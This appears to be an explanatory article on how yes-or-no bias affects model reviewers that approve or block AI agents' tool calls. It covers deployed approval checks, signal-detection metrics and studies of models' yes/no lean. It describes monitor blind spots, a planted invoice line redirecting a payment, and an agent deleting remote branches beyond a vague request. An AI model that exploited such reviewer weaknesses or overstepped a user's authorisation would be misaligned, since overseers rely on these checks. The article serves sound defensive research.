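# Acquiescence bias in yes-or-no approval checks on AI agent actions

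## What an approval check decides and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. The model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next request. Some of these calls delete files, send data or spend money, so developers often add an approval check. The check allows or blocks a proposed action, which is a tool call or command that the agent has written but the software has not yet run.

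In many systems, a separate language model call gives the verdict, often as a single "yes" or "no". Survey researchers have known for decades that people tend to agree with yes-or-no questions regardless of the subject, which they call acquiescence bias. If a language model reviewer had a similar tendency, the damage would depend on whether "yes" means approving or blocking the action.

### From a tool call to its execution

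Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files, and the agent writes a shell command that deletes a directory and everything in it. The directory still exists until the command runs. In *PROVISO*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "commitment point" for the moment when the agent has proposed an action and the executor has not yet run it. This is the last moment when saying "no" is enough to prevent the deletion.

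Fixed rules usually decide which actions need review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, run without review. So do file edits inside the project directory, which the user can inspect through version control. All other actions, including shell commands and web fetches, go to a reviewer, and the deletion falls in this tier. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a request goes to review only when an action would cross that boundary. If the sandbox permits writing to the directory, the same deletion could therefore run in Codex without review, and the approval check could not catch it.

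A person may answer the question, as in the manual mode of both products. The model that wrote the command may also answer it, in the same conversation or a fresh one. Both companies now offer a third option, in which a separate model call with its own instructions answers. OpenAI says its version changes the reviewer but grants no new permissions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the roles are separated because the main agent is working to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

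A reviewer can seldom tell from the command alone whether a deletion is harmful, so it also needs some of the conversation. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. Anthropic says this action should be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. The same command would have been acceptable if the user had explicitly asked to delete the remote branches. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls, while OpenAI's also receives the agent's visible updates and the tool outputs.

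Some deployed checks ask whether to allow something, and others ask whether to block it. The Codex reviewer decides whether an action should run. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier outputs a single token, and "yes" means block. The documentation for NVIDIA's guardrails software includes a check on incoming user messages (not on tool calls) that ends "Should the user message be blocked (Yes or No)?" In a related NVIDIA example, the model must answer "yes" to block, but the function that wraps the check returns True when the message may pass, so it converts the model's "yes" to False.

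If the verdict allows the deletion, the software deletes the directory. If the verdict blocks it, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way to proceed. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

### Two errors, and why the approval rate hides one of them

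A false approval lets through a harmful or wrong action, and a false block stops a harmless, wanted one. Anthropic reports these errors as a false-negative rate (the share of dangerous actions that pass) and a false-positive rate (the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks), treating blocking as the positive result.

A false approval can do more harm than a false block. With the retry arrangement just described, the agent usually just has to try again after a false block, whereas the user can lose the directory after a false approval. But even a correct block can leave the task unfinished. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that must pay an invoice to account B, where the invoice contains a planted line redirecting the money to account C. A check that blocks the transfer to C prevents a theft but leaves the invoice unpaid.

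Because harmful actions are rare in ordinary use, the share of actions a reviewer approves, which is the easiest statistic to obtain, is almost worthless as evidence of safety. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A reviewer that approves everything is right 980 times, or 98% of the time, but stops no harmful actions. A second reviewer catches 18 of the 20 harmful actions and wrongly blocks 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It is right 949 times, or 94.9% of the time, so it has lower accuracy than the first reviewer even though it stops most of the harmful actions.

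The algebra shows how little the approval rate can reveal. Write *h* for the share of actions that are harmful, *a* for the false-approval rate among them, and *b* for the false-block rate among the harmless ones. The approval rate is then

approval rate = (1 − *h*)(1 − *b*) + *h* × *a*

When *h* is 0.02, replacing a reviewer that catches every harmful action (*a* = 0) with one that catches none (*a* = 1) raises the approval rate by two percentage points. A small change in *b* would completely hide that increase.

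An approval rate alone does not show how many dangerous actions a reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot in which the Codex reviewer approved 713 of 720 actions. They list the approval rate on real traffic, 99.1%, as a measure of usability and assess safety separately by counting how many constructed dangerous cases the reviewer denies. For human reviewers, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an approval rate of 97%, but finding out how much such reviewers miss took an experiment with a planted dangerous command.

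### Sensitivity and criterion

Each of the two error rates depends both on how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones and on how ready it is to approve when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two properties.

The theory supposes that each action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is safe. Harmless actions give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer approves whatever lies above a cut-off. Let *H* be the share of harmless actions that the reviewer approves and *F* the share of harmful actions that it approves. Let *z* be the function that converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is zero. Then

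sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the two distributions. It is zero for any reviewer whose approvals do not depend on harm. The criterion locates the cut-off: negative values mean readiness to approve, positive values readiness to block. (Counting blocked harmful actions as the successes instead leaves *d′* unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*.)

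Anthropic's classifier is a convenient example because its two stages share almost the same prompt. The first stage is told to err on the side of blocking and answers in one token. The second stage reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic and let through 6.6% of a set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That makes *H* 0.915 and *F* 0.066, so *d′* is 1.37 + 1.51 = 2.88 and *c* is 0.07, close to neutral. The full pipeline blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic and let through 17% of the unauthorised actions, which gives a *d′* of 3.61 and a *c* of −0.85.

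The reasoning in the second stage therefore made the check both more lenient and better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. If it had only moved the cut-off and left *d′* at 2.88, the pipeline would have let through about 28% of the harmful actions and blocked 1.1% of the harmless ones. These values are rough, because the harmful set had only 52 actions and the formulas assume two normal distributions of equal width.

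The distinction also helps in design. Yan and colleagues first train their controller to estimate which action is better, then use separate data to choose how much evidence it needs before departing from the default.

A reviewer may approve readily because it sets a low bar for safety or because it has a habit of answering "yes". The criterion cannot distinguish these causes when the only question asked is "Should it run?", because both produce identical numbers.

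### Acquiescence in human surveys

Survey researchers found the same ambiguity in questionnaires. Krosnick's (1999) review, *Survey Research*, defines acquiescence as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content" and puts the average effect at about 10%. Braun (2025) cites this figure in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*.

The estimate of about 10% rests on several kinds of comparison. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. In eight others, 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered it beside its alternative. People also guess "agree" more often than "disagree" when an experimenter asks them no question and tells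 them to imagine what the answer might be. Because these comparisons measure different quantities, "about 10%" is a rough summary of their size and can't be assumed to hold for a new questionnaire, still less for an approval check.

Krosnick reviews three explanations for acquiescence bias. Psychologists have mostly attributed it to personality, since some people are agreeable in general, including when they answer questionnaires. Sociologists have attributed it to status, arguing that respondents defer to interviewers they see as their superiors. Krosnick favours satisficing, which means settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. People tend to look first for reasons to agree, and a tired or unmotivated respondent stops before considering reasons to disagree.

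The evidence Krosnick collects fits satisficing best. Acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when respondents are tired, and among people with more limited cognitive skills. The findings on status are split about evenly. However, people acquiesce no more on topics that matter little to them, which goes against satisficing. Krosnick also notes that yes-or-no questions may produce less acquiescence than agree/disagree or true/false questions. These findings don't automatically apply to a language model, whose training may have given it a habit of answering that doesn't come from anything like courtesy or fatigue.

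The standard remedy for acquiescence bias is to reverse the wording of some items. If half the statements in a questionnaire express a view and half express its opposite, a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle of the scale instead of at one end. Reversed wording can also be used to test for the bias. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes experiments in which Hill and Roberts (2023) randomly assigned people to opposite versions of yes-or-no questions and found that acquiescence inflates estimates of how many people hold conspiratorial beliefs. The same article traces one relationship in the original data to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, so answers given without reading the question can be mistaken for a psychological finding.

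A researcher who wants a total score can correct for acquiescence bias by averaging over reversed items, but an approval check usually relies on a one-word answer to one question about one action. Any tendency the reviewer has to favor yes or no therefore directly affects the decision.

### Flip pairs and the yes-lean

To find the lean, one can put the survey researchers' reversal to the reviewer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses the term flip pair for two forms of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the response. For an approval check the useful pair consists of two questions about the same action in which "yes" means opposite things: "Should it run?" and "Should it be blocked?" The yes-lean is the two rates of "yes" added together, minus one:

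yes-lean = P(yes to "Should it run?") + P(yes to "Should it be blocked?") − 1

Suppose a reviewer says "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether to approve an action and 45% of the time when asked whether to block it. The yes-lean is 0.80 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.25. A consistent reviewer that approved 80% of the time would block 20% of the time, giving a yes-lean of zero.

If each answer must be "yes" or "no", the yes-lean also equals the share of cases in which the reviewer says "yes" to both questions minus the share in which it says "no" to both. The human averages of 22% and 10% therefore give a yes-lean of 0.12. Huang's bias term for such a pair is the same quantity in different notation. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) reports half of this quantity as "keying bias", so its figures must be doubled for comparison. The questions in both papers were about moral dilemmas and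 stories, not tool calls.

Huang and colleagues estimate both the bias and the underlying judgment, which they calculate by averaging the results from the two wordings. In the example, the reviewer approves 80% of actions when asked "Should it run?" and 55% when asked "Should it be blocked?", where a "no" counts as approval. The average is 67.5%, so the first wording raises the approval rate by 12.5 points and the second lowers it by the same amount. Over 1,000 actions, the first wording produces 250 more approvals than the second.

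A bias toward answering "yes" therefore adds approvals under the first wording and blocks under the second. Extra approvals of harmful actions are false approvals, and extra blocks of harmless actions are false blocks. In a filter that reads "yes" as "block", such as the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, this bias would make the check stricter. A bias toward "no" would have the opposite effect in each case.

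The table gives invented rates for four reviewers.

| Reviewer | "Yes" to "Should it run?" | "Yes" to "Should it be blocked?" | Yes-lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and strict | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Consistent and lenient | 95% | 5% | 0 |
| Pulled toward "yes" | 80% | 45% | 0.25 |
| Answering at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The random reviewer in the bottom row has a yes-lean of zero but no sensitivity, so a yes-lean of zero does not show that a reviewer is good. The measure also depends on the two questions being true opposites. A reviewer might reasonably answer "no" to both about a command that is pointless but harmless, and its yes-lean would then be negative even without a bias toward either word.

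Acquiescence is easy to confuse with three other faults. The first is general leniency, which is a low bar for safety. A lenient reviewer answers "yes" when asked whether to run an action and "no" when asked whether to block it, so flipping the question doesn't change its decisions. The second is favouring one's own work, which depends on who appears to have written the action, regardless of whether "yes" or "no" means approval. It includes self-attribution bias, in which a reviewer judges an action more favourably because the conversation presents it as the reviewer's own. The third is sycophancy, or deferring to a user's stated view. It requires a view to defer to, and Huang notes that the prompts in his experiments expressed none.

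## Whether language models lean toward "yes"

Researchers have asked language models yes-or-no questions about personality, contract clauses, everyday facts and moral dilemmas, and have measured either the lean toward "yes" or a quantity that can be converted to it. Some results show a lean toward "yes" and others a lean toward "no", and in several studies the direction changes with the model or the subject. None of the questions were about tool calls, so the results are relevant to an approval check only if they reflect a general tendency.

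### Early questionnaire studies

In one early report, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire in which some items describe a trait, such as extraversion, and others its opposite. They compared how strongly each model agreed with the two kinds of item on a five-point scale. A consistent respondent would score 0 on their measure, and one who agreed strongly with everything would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored 1.5. About a million people who had taken the same test online averaged close to zero.

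The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. But they may have agreed because a language model has no obvious facts about its own sociability to consult. A model asked about a particular shell command would have facts to consult.

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation on yes-or-no versions of 176 ordinary survey questions, which they made by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". Braun reports that they found no consistent pattern, while Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe slight acquiescence under heavily suggestive wording. Braun also objects to the method because it is not always clear whether "yes" to "wouldn't you agree?" expresses agreement.

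### Braun's legal questions, recalculated

Braun's own experiment was far larger, with nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. In one task, the models had to decide whether a contract clause caps liability, and in another, whether a sentence defines a term. Five models, all released by early 2025, answered every item under five wordings of the question. The neutral wording offered two named options, such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". The other four asked for "yes" or "no". One of these was a plain question, and the others began "Do you agree that…", "Don't you agree that…" and "Do you disagree that…".

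If A is the option named first in the neutral wording and B is the other, "yes" means A in the "agree" question and B in the "disagree" question.

In English, the plain yes-or-no question produced between 31% and 203% more "no" answers than the neutral question produced B answers, depending on the model. The "agree" question had a similar effect. The "disagree" question also produced more "no" answers than the neutral question produced B answers in four of the five models. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

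That conclusion depends on the neutral question being a fair baseline, which it wasn't. According to the answer key, A was correct for 1,679 of the 3,394 English items, or 49%, but the five models chose A for 86%, 80%, 88%, 52% and 63% of them. The neutral question always listed A first, which may account for some of the excess. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 479 B answers to the neutral question, so any move toward the correct proportion would appear as a large percentage increase in "no".

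The comparison for the "disagree" question has another problem. "No" means A there, but Braun compares the count of "no" with the neutral count of B. Llama-3.1-8B said "no" 1,390 times. That is 190% more than its 479 neutral B answers, but 52% fewer than its 2,915 neutral A answers, which match "no" in meaning. When answers are matched by meaning, all five models moved toward B under both wordings, saying "no" more often to the "agree" question and "yes" more often to the "disagree" question. An inflated count of A in the neutral condition would produce this pattern.

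A flip pair does without the neutral baseline, and the "agree" and "disagree" questions form one. Braun does not calculate a yes-lean, so the figures below are a recalculation from his published counts. For Llama-3.1-8B:

yes-lean = 2,279/3,394 + 2,004/3,394 − 1 = 0.671 + 0.590 − 1 = 0.26

| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Yes-lean | Correct on "agree" | Correct on "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
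| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 0.26 | 74% | 51% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 0.20 | 80% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 0.28 | 72% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 0.30 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −0.02 | 82% | 72% |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes" on this measure, and GPT-4o shows almost no lean either way. The same calculation on the Polish task gives a positive value for every model, from 0.07 for Gemma to 0.62 for Llama-3.3-70B. The German values range from −0.15 to 0.34.

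The last two columns are a reason not to be confident in the opposite conclusion either. Three of the models answered 74% to 81% of the "agree" questions correctly but did no better on the "disagree" question than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Much of the measured lean therefore comes from these models' inability to handle the "disagree" question.

The models may have misread "disagree" as "agree". A model that did so every time would answer "yes" at the same rate, *p*, to both questions, giving it a yes-lean of 2*p* − 1. For Llama-3.1-8B this predicts 0.34, close to the measured 0.26. But it wrongly predicts a negative yes-lean for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, which answered "yes" to the "agree" question only 42% and 38% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to "Do you disagree?" for 89% of the items where "yes" was right and 95% of those where it was wrong. The model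 seems to have defaulted to "yes" when it had trouble interpreting the question. It may also have defaulted to the first option, since every prompt listed "Yes" before "No".

On the plain yes-or-no question, which gives a third reading of the same data, two models answered "yes" more often than the answer key (59% and 71% of the time) and three answered it less often (37% or 38%). This comparison can't separate a preference for a word from a strict or loose idea of what counts as a cap on liability, whereas a flip pair can. Overall, the results give some evidence of a lean toward "yes" in four older models, on a question that most of them answered badly. They don't establish a general lean toward "no".

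### Questions with known answers

Bhatt and Ivanova asked easy questions with equal numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, which avoided both the awkward wording and the uncertain baseline. They tested 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions.

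One set had 2,100 questions that drew on general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other set had 2,056 questions, each with a sentence of context. For example, one context said that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and the questions were whether Chao is helping Yan and whether Chao is hindering Yan. These come close to flip pairs, because the same context appears with opposite verbs. The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability.

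Their bias score is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. When "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions, the score equals the rate of "yes" where "yes" is correct, plus the rate of "yes" where "no" is correct, minus one. It therefore has the same form and range as the yes-lean, but it uses pairs of questions with opposite correct answers instead of two wordings of a question about the same action.

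The direction of the bias depended on the questions. Without instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward "yes" on general knowledge, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no" on the questions with context. Adding a one-line instruction and two worked examples turned MPT's slight lean toward "yes" on general knowledge into a lean toward "no", and did the same to Falcon on the questions with context. Models within a family tended to shift in the same direction. A developer could not have predicted a model's direction on one set of questions from its direction on the other.

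*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) found a more uniform lean toward "yes". It tested nine open models, from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, on cases from law, finance and medicine. Each case came with questions naming either the correct category or a wrong one, in plain and negated forms, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The models were more accurate when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no", except for the Phi models on questions that named a wrong category. This gap is a lean toward "yes", because a model that wrongly answers a question whose correct answer is "no" has said "yes".

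Kim and colleagues also counted the cases in which a model answered every "yes" question or every "no" question correctly. Mistral 7B got all the "yes" questions right in 30.8% of cases and all the "no" questions right in none. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19.2% and 0.3%. This measure magnifies a lean toward one answer, because a model that always said "yes" would score 100% and 0%. Larger models had smaller gaps, such as 4.9% and 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, while Phi-3 scored slightly higher on the "no" questions.

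These results apply to approval checks less well than their uniform direction suggests. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was only 52% to 61%, so the models were often close to guessing. Many of the questions also ended in "correct?" or "right?", which invites a "yes". *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues) treats adding such an agreement-seeking phrase and replacing a word with its opposite as separate kinds of rewording. An approval check that asks "Should it run?" has no such phrase, unlike one that asks "This command is safe, right?"

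Even in formal logic, the direction of the bias depends on the type of claim. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) confirms a bias toward "yes" for plain true-or-false statements, but the same models leaned toward rejecting statements about what must be true.

### Moral questions

Moral dilemmas resemble approval checks in that both ask whether somebody should do something. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. According to Huang, the models gave the same answer to both questions far more often than differences in framing would lead people to, and they did so consistently when asked again. The contradictions included both double "yes" and double "no" answers.

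Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, report a signed figure identical to the yes-lean. They showed 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal of the form "They should do X" or "They should not do X", and required the model to agree or disagree. Pooled by group, the yes-lean was −0.54 for four small open-weight models, −0.08 for eight US commercial models and +0.16 for four Chinese models. The groups also differ in size and in how the researchers ran them, so country of origin may not explain the gap.

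The small models agreed with about 24% of the "should" proposals and about 23% of the "should not" proposals. Disagreeing with both sides of a question is the opposite of acquiescence, although Elkins and Chun use that term for this deviation. Rejecting both proposals is coherent if the action is seen as allowed but not required, but human annotators found that view in only one of 198 sampled responses.

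One of the dilemmas concerns a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The US commercial models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob it and only 2% of the time that he should not. The annotators' reading of the sample suggests that disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" did not always mean supporting the robbery. Of 102 responses across the dilemmas that the forced choice counted as endorsing the action, 39 did not really endorse it, and 25 of those gave reasons against it. The models had apparently used "disagree" to express disapproval of the act rather than to answer the statement. The response format may have encouraged this, because the model had to choose before it wrote any reasoning.

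A similar slip would be dangerous in an approval check. A reviewer asked "Should this deletion be blocked?" might answer "no" because it objects to the deletion, and the software would then delete the directory. Elkins and Chun did not test operational decisions, so this possible failure is undocumented but worth looking for.

Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on current models. They collected 1.1 million replies to up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and switched reasoning off for several of them. They asked opposite questions about each story, such as whether what a character did was wrong and whether it was right. On the plain questions, the models leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. The average yes-lean was −0.22, which is double the −0.11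 they report.

The size of the lean varied with the combination of model and language, so a measurement in English is weak evidence of how far the same model leans in Japanese. The questions are also less exact opposites than "run" and "block", since an act may be neither right nor wrong, and this could explain part of the −0.22.

When the same models answered with a letter standing for a full statement, such as "I support what Elsa did", they leaned toward whichever statement contained the word used in the question. This preference for the view named in the question was absent when agreeing with it meant saying "yes". Huang's earlier experiments separate the effects of answer word, printed position and verdict, and show that a model with almost no lean toward "yes" can still strongly prefer one verdict.

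Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, also report a negative tendency. Their models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts, and gave more "negative" judgments when choosing between two options than when using a continuous scale. This is weak evidence that models lean toward the word "no", because the study instructed them to simulate human answers and a negative sentiment label is not the same as "no".

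### Where a lean could come from

#### Word frequency

*First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that "yes" may be overrepresented in training data and that models therefore give it a higher probability. This is one of several conjectures in the paper.

If a model has a fixed preference for one word, that preference should be visible even when there is no question. Bhatt and Ivanova tested a version of this idea by measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with no preceding text and subtracting them from the model's scores on each real question. A change in bias of −100% would mean that the correction had removed the lean exactly. Without instructions or examples, the changes were −151% on general knowledge questions and −136% on questions with context, so the correction created an opposite lean. With instructions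 and examples, the changes were −56% on one set and −208% on the other.

Another correction worked much better. The researchers estimated the average lean from 80% of a question set and used it to adjust the other 20%, which changed the bias by −91% to −106%, so most of the lean depended on the kind of question asked. A fixed preference for a common word cannot explain why one model leans in opposite directions on two sets. Correcting a reviewer's lean therefore requires estimating it from the kind of actions the reviewer will see.

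#### Training that rewards agreement

Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-trained models had less bias than their base models on both question sets, with average reductions of 0.04 to 0.17. Developers train chat models on human judgments of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. If this training had created a general habit of saying "yes", the bias should have increased. The models tested are small by current standards, so heavier training in newer systems could have a different effect.

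A simple habit of agreeing also does not easily explain the answers to the moral questions. It would raise agreement with both "should" and "should not", but the small models in Elkins and Chun's study rejected both. The eight current models that Huang and colleagues tested leaned toward "no" throughout, despite extensive training on human preferences. Such training may well encourage sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic without favoring the word "yes".

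Training could also push models toward "no". Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, and Elkins and Chun raise the possibility that a model learns to react to alarming keywords without working out what the whole sentence proposes. Such a model would answer "Disagree" because the sentence contains the word "rob". None of these studies compared models with and without such training, so this explanation remains a guess.

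#### Poor handling of negation

Elkins and Chun favour a surface-matching explanation, in which a model responds to the action words and largely ignores "not". A model that ignores the negation agrees with both proposals at the same rate, *p*, so its yes-lean is 2*p* − 1, the same formula as for the misread legal questions. For the small models, *p* was about 0.24, so the predicted yes-lean was −0.52, and the measured value was −0.54.

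The direction of this kind of lean depends on the material. Proposals that a model mostly rejects, such as robbing a store, give a *p* below one half and an apparent lean toward "no", while proposals that it mostly accepts give an apparent lean toward "yes". Two experiments could therefore appear to show opposite biases when the models in both had simply failed to process the question. Approval checks deal mostly with harmless actions, so a reviewer that failed to distinguish "blocked" from "run" would probably say "yes" whichever word the question used. If the question was whether an action should be blocked, it would then block a great deal of ordinary work.

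Reasoning before answering seems to make models less sensitive to how a proposal is phrased. Elkins and Chun measured how much each model's apparent endorsement of an action changed across four phrasings of the proposal. The largest swing was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it. Making the models' output deterministic did not reduce the swings, so random variation between answers was not the main cause.

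Some apparent failures with negation are differences in how "yes" and "no" are used to answer negative questions. In English, a person who does not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues had models begin a sentence with "yes" or "no" and interpreted that word by a fixed rule. It conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The judgment in the full sentence usually matched what the model said elsewhere. A check that asks "Shouldn't this be blocked?" and reads only the first word of the reply could therefore reverse a sound decision.

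However, negation can't explain the lean toward "no" that Huang and colleagues found, because their questions didn't contain the word "not". Their results also don't fit a surplus of "yes" in training text or a general reward for agreement, and the cause of the lean is still unknown.

### What can be said about direction

The evidence does not show that language models generally lean toward "yes". The clearest evidence of such a lean comes from older or smaller models, often on questions that confused them or invited agreement. The broadest measurement of current models did not find one, but it covers moral judgments, mostly made without extended reasoning. Developers have no good basis for assuming that a model reviewing tool calls leans either way. A low catch rate alone is not evidence of a lean toward "yes".

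If the average yes-lean of −0.22 carried over to an approval check, the approval rate would be 22 percentage points lower with "Should it run?" than with "Should it be blocked?"

However, an effect of that size is impossible on routine traffic. Let *s* be the share of actions a reviewer approves, averaged over the two wordings. Both approval rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the size of the yes-lean cannot exceed twice the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. A reviewer that approves 99% of actions can have a yes-lean of at most 0.02 in either direction. Researchers choose moral dilemmas because the answers are uncertain, and that uncertainty makes a much larger lean possible.

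The limit applies to the average over all actions, not to each kind of action. Suppose 1% of actions are hard cases, in which the reviewer says "yes" 75% of the time to both "Should it run?" and "Should it be blocked?" Its yes-lean on those cases is 0.50, but they add only 0.005 to the average. A measurement on ordinary tool calls could easily miss a yes-lean that determines whether dangerous calls are approved.

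## How often model reviewers pass bad work and bad actions

A bias toward one answer matters only if it changes which bad cases get through. To count those cases, researchers need to know which ones are bad. People can label work such as feedback on a student's program by hand. For agent actions, researchers usually collect or build examples they already know are harmful. In published tests, model reviewers miss anywhere from a few percent to over 80% of harmful actions, largely because the tests differ in what they ask the reviewer to notice and what they show it.

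### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Every model then judged the feedback from all 14. Along with the feedback, the judge received the problem, the student's code, the test results and a corrected program. It had to write a short analysis of each piece of feedback before labelling it "valid" or "invalid". Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. They counted a piece of feedback as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program.

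Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback items but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid items (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

Ordinary statistics hide this weakness because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. Take a judge at the edge of the typical range, which accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones:

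accuracy = 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.907

pass rate = 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 0.944

A judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 92.5%, so 90.7% is less impressive than it looks. The pass rate is only two points above the true share of valid items. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 81.5%, so ranking by accuracy would put the judge that caught the most bad feedback below one that accepted everything.

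These judges were both lenient and poor at telling good feedback from bad. The example judge has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.08 and a criterion (*c*) of −1.21, compared with 1.07 and −0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this rough estimate, Gemini was no better at telling good feedback from bad but used a stricter cut-off for accepting items. With a neutral cut-off, the example judge would catch about 70% of invalid items but reject about 30% of valid ones.

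Jain and colleagues call the pattern "agreeableness bias". It may not be acquiescence bias, because the judges chose between "valid" and "invalid" and nobody reversed the question. The prompt may also have encouraged acceptance, since it contained one worked example and the feedback item printed from that example is labeled "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge whose acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above human consensus when most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances. An equal skew toward rejection did not lower the rate below consensus. That paper's main experiment used four examples, so a single example could have a smaller effect.

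Judges of computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, are often lenient too. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an agent had completed its task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. These ratios depend partly on how many failed attempts a test contains, but most judges also recognised successes more reliably than failures. A few, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict.

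### Votes, vetoes and corrected pass rates

A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Voting helps when judges make different mistakes, but these judges tended to make the same ones. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, compared with the about 4% expected if each judge had independently caught 20% of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found correlated votes in juries made up of a single model, with estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

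A veto gives more weight to the minority. The best voting rule Jain and colleagues found let any four of the 14 judges reject a piece of feedback. It caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. Finding that four was the best number required human labels. An approval check built this way would make 14 model calls for every proposed action.

Their last remedy leaves the individual verdicts alone and corrects the overall pass rate. Let *g* be the true share of valid items from one feedback writer, *v⁺* the share of valid items that a judge accepts, and *v⁻* the share of invalid items that it rejects. If the judge's two rates are known, the earlier formula for a reviewer's approval rate can be solved for *g*:

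*g* = (pass rate + *v⁻* − 1) / (*v⁺* + *v⁻* − 1)

For the example judge this gives 0.194 / 0.21, or about 0.92, which recovers the true share. But the small denominator makes the correction sensitive to errors in its inputs. A developer who believed the judge caught 20% of invalid items instead of 25% would get 0.90.

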